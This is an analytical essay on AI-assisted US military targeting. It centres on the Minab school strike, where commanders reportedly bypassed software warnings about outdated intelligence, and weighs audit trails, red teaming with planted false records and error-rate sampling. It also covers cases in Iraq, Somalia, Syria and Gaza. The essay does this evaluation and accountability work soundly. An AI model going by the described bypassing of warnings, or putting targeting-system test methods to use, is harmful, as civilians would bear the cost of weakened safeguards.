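On the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead, 123 of them children. Minab's prosecutor gives 156, including 120 pupils and an unborn child. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the toll at 175 or more.

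US databases listed the school as a military facility, although walls and separate entrances had apparently cut it off from the neighbouring base by 2017. A 2018 satellite image showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises these details from a Bloomberg investigation. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on Los Angeles Times reporting. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late.

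The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the walls and the football pitch had appeared, so its age alone can't explain the mistake. Someone must have failed to recognise a school in the picture, or trusted the database without checking the imagery.

Cohen's sources said that senior commanders bypassed software warnings about severely outdated intelligence for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The warnings were part of the platform staff use to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

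US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and had few people left whose job was to protect civilians. Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's cuts had reduced the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. None of the remaining staff reviewed the site before the strike. It is unclear whether anyone asked intelligence agencies to vet the target, a step US doctrine leaves optional.

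### Has the Pentagon published its findings?

By 11 March, investigators had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible for the Iran school strike, according to The New York Times (2026). The officer leading the inquiry submitted findings to Central Command in April. Lawmakers demanded their release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

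The command had also not ordered the last stage of the usual damage assessment, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage, and that it was taking time because the failures went back years.

In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the nearly finished report until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). RIA Novosti's *Хегсет* (2026) reported that Hegseth said on 20 October that the inquiry was continuing and the department would publish the results when the time came. The department appears not to have released the report by early December.

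### Was it people or AI?

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, who blamed human error. They said that analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. They also said that US forces use AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the compound was a fixed site that had probably been on a list for years. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the strike, since a simple internet search could have revealed the school. An article in Lawfare, a US publication on national security law, also blames a flawed process for selecting targets.

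Albergotti's article appeared in March, before the investigating officer submitted any findings. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the inquiry had named over-reliance on AI as one of several causes. Staff had used Maven to cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and some people at Central Command expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

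These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. None of them describes a model analysing the school and labelling it a base. Relying on software for a check it doesn't perform is a human error, but the software's buyers and makers can prevent it by testing what the software checks and telling users the result. The sources also have their own interests, since officers may prefer to blame a product and Palantir has a product to protect.

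Maven's role in this strike is still unclear. Claude reportedly helped Maven generate about 1,000 targets on the first day, and a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus says that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. But "supported" could mean that Maven nominated a target, ranked it or just displayed it on a map. Central Command declined in March to comment on whether AI had a role.

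### What each check would have done at Minab

The judgements in this table are inferences from press reports, and the unpublished findings could overturn them.

| Check | Before the strike | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Audit trail | Would have missed the error, unless unresolved warnings blocked approval | Would explain who saw the warnings and what they did |
| Instrumented explanation | Might have exposed the error by linking the target to its old image | Would show how much the database entry mattered |
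| Repeatable red teaming | Tests with decoys would have missed it; tests with planted false records would probably have exposed the weakness | Could show whether a fix works |
| Demographic stress test | Would have missed it | Would add little |

An audit trail would not have caught the wrong entry, because it records correct and incorrect entries alike. It would mainly be useful for settling the dispute about the roles of people and AI, because it would show what Maven displayed, who dismissed the warnings and how many others they had dismissed that day. It might not have led anyone to the analyst's note from 2019, because the two systems weren't connected, but a search of both by location would have found it.

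Software could have blocked staff from submitting a target for approval until someone compared the old image with a recent one. Commanders would have objected to the delay, especially if such warnings were common. But if each comparison took ten minutes, checking all 1,000 targets would take 167 hours of work, or a little over eight hours for 20 analysts. That seems manageable for fixed sites on a list compiled over decades, although a commander in a hurry could still order staff to override the block.

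An explanation such as "listed as a naval facility" would only have repeated the error. A link to the image would have let a reviewer see the football pitch, if the imagery was from about 2019, but a reviewer with seconds per target might not have opened it. If staff took the site straight from an old list, there was no model output to explain, so heat maps and tests of faithfulness would not have applied.

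Nobody had disguised the school, so a red team that tested Maven only with camouflage and decoys could have given it a perfect score. A better test would have planted out-of-date records among real ones and run the whole targeting process at wartime speed. This would have shown whether Maven flagged such records, as some staff expected, and whether commanders acted on the warnings. If 1% of 1,000 targets on the first day had a wrong entry and reviewers caught 90% of the errors, one wrong target would still get through. The real figure could be worse than the exercise suggested, because commanders have more reason to bypass a warning during a war than during an exercise.

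Measuring how often a detector misses children would not have helped, because nothing reported suggests that anyone used a detector to look for people at the school. It would work better to test places the same way. Testers could draw random entries from the target database, compare each with current imagery, and report errors separately for sites near schools, clinics and homes. If 1% of entries were wrong, a sample of 299 would have a 95% chance of including at least one wrong entry. The sample would probably have missed this particular school, but commanders would have learned from any error found that the list was unsafe to use without rechecking.

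### What Central Command changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which cites Bloomberg. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a civilian use. The command now uses more public information in its targeting process and has tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Maven still can't correct the official database, so another system that uses the same entry could repeat the error.

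The changes address the reported failure directly, but analysts who believe that Maven now catches outdated intelligence may check less themselves. Whether targeting has become safer depends on how many wrong entries the new function misses and how many false alarms it raises, since commanders reportedly bypassed the earlier warnings. Testers could measure both with planted records, but no such results appear to be public.

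Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Minab supports them in one respect, because people approved that target and their approval did not make up for the wrong entry.

### A death in Iraq that nobody can trace

An earlier case shows more clearly why a missing audit trail matters. On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. One strike, on a parked car, killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing nearby. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence. Central Command's chief technology officer had told Bloomberg that computer vision helped to find targets for that night's attacks.

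Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that when journalists asked whether AI had contributed to the civilian's death, a spokesperson first said an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those the technology officer had described. Both statements could be true, because an investigation that never examines the software will find no sign of it. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US civilian-harm assessments and says none had examined the technology used to choose the target.

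A record of the model version and its output, attached to the strike, would have shown whether AI played any part in al-Rawi's death. It would not have saved him, but without such records the force can't compare strikes that used AI with strikes that didn't, so it can't find out whether the software makes errors more or less common.

### Maven in Somalia

The lack of such records also limits the most ambitious attempt to measure Maven's effect on civilians. In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept compared alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after US forces introduced Maven there in December 2017. The figures come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), and the deaths per strike are calculated from them.

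| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths reflects the larger number of strikes. Had the earlier rate of deaths per strike continued, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The remaining 19 reflect a higher toll per strike, but that evidence is weak. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine and one in five of 153 is about 31, so the difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance.

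Other changes make it even harder to isolate Maven's effect. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to rely more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the toll without AI. The Intercept itself writes that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

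The analysis therefore can't show that Maven increased civilian deaths. It does weaken confident claims that Maven made targeting more precise, since a large improvement should have reduced deaths per strike unless the looser rules hid it. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The department could test that claim by comparing strikes made with and without Maven under the same rules, if it recorded which strikes used Maven.

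A 2019 US raid in Syria shows another way a detector's good results can mislead. During the attack on Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi's compound, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, according to Shabibi. The ground commander called in a strike, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. He said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

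In a test of the detector, that vehicle would count as a correct detection, because it was there. If Barakat's account is right, the error was in judging what the vehicle was doing. Testing the detector alone would not have exposed that error, and an audit trail could only have shown afterwards what the commander knew.

### How accurate was Maven?

The first Maven models had a detection accuracy below 30%, and at times below 10%, in unfamiliar terrain with uncertain conditions, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, as relayed by Bot Mutiny. In March 2026 Airwars also gave a figure below 30% for deserts where weather can abruptly change the landscape, and reported that snow, dense foliage and decoys hinder the system. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing whether "accuracy" means recall, precision or something else. They can't be confidently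 applied to Somalia, because engineers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there, and they are poor evidence about current versions.

Tests in each kind of terrain would have exposed the problem before a unit relied on the software there, which makes this the clearest case for ordinary test and evaluation. The early developers seem to have had less reason for caution in Somalia, although the risk to civilians there was no lower. Maven's integration lead told Manson that it was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, and she writes that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high".

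Whether a weak detector makes targeting worse also depends on how well human analysts do with the same footage. The 2023 and 2024 exercises that compared a small cell using Maven with its much larger predecessor measured productivity and don't show which cell made more mistakes. A fair test would give both groups the same footage and time limit, and report false positives and missed targets separately.

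### Israel's Lavender system

Unlike a vehicle detector, Lavender reportedly nominates people. Airwars writes that Lavender at one stage identified 37,000 potential targets in Gaza from their apparent links to Hamas. An Israeli intelligence source who described the 20-second reviews said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At 20 seconds per name, one officer could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours.

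The Israeli military rejects the reported figures. It also argues that its AI systems make attacks more precise, as the Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* notes. The same essay quotes the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who says that AI gave the army the results of carpet bombing with the legitimacy of a "data-driven assault". An unnamed source's account of his own practice doesn't establish how the whole army worked, and neither does an official denial without records.

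These are again inferences, but if the system works as reported, the four checks would help in different ways than at Minab. An audit trail could settle the dispute over review times. An explanation that listed the links behind each name could have exposed some errors before a strike, such as a man whose only connection to Hamas was a relative, though a reviewer could hardly have spotted them in 20 seconds. A red team could test whether fighters could avoid nomination by changing their habits, or could make civilians look suspicious.

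Tests across groups matter most here, because the links that connect a fighter to Hamas may also connect a police officer, an aid worker or a neighbour. An error rate of 5% among 37,000 names would mean 1,850 people wrongly nominated. Investigators could measure this rate to within about two percentage points from a random sample of 400 names, and a larger sample would show which groups were wrongly nominated most often. They would need evidence about each person that was independent of Lavender and its assumptions. For many of the dead in Gaza, that evidence may no longer exist.
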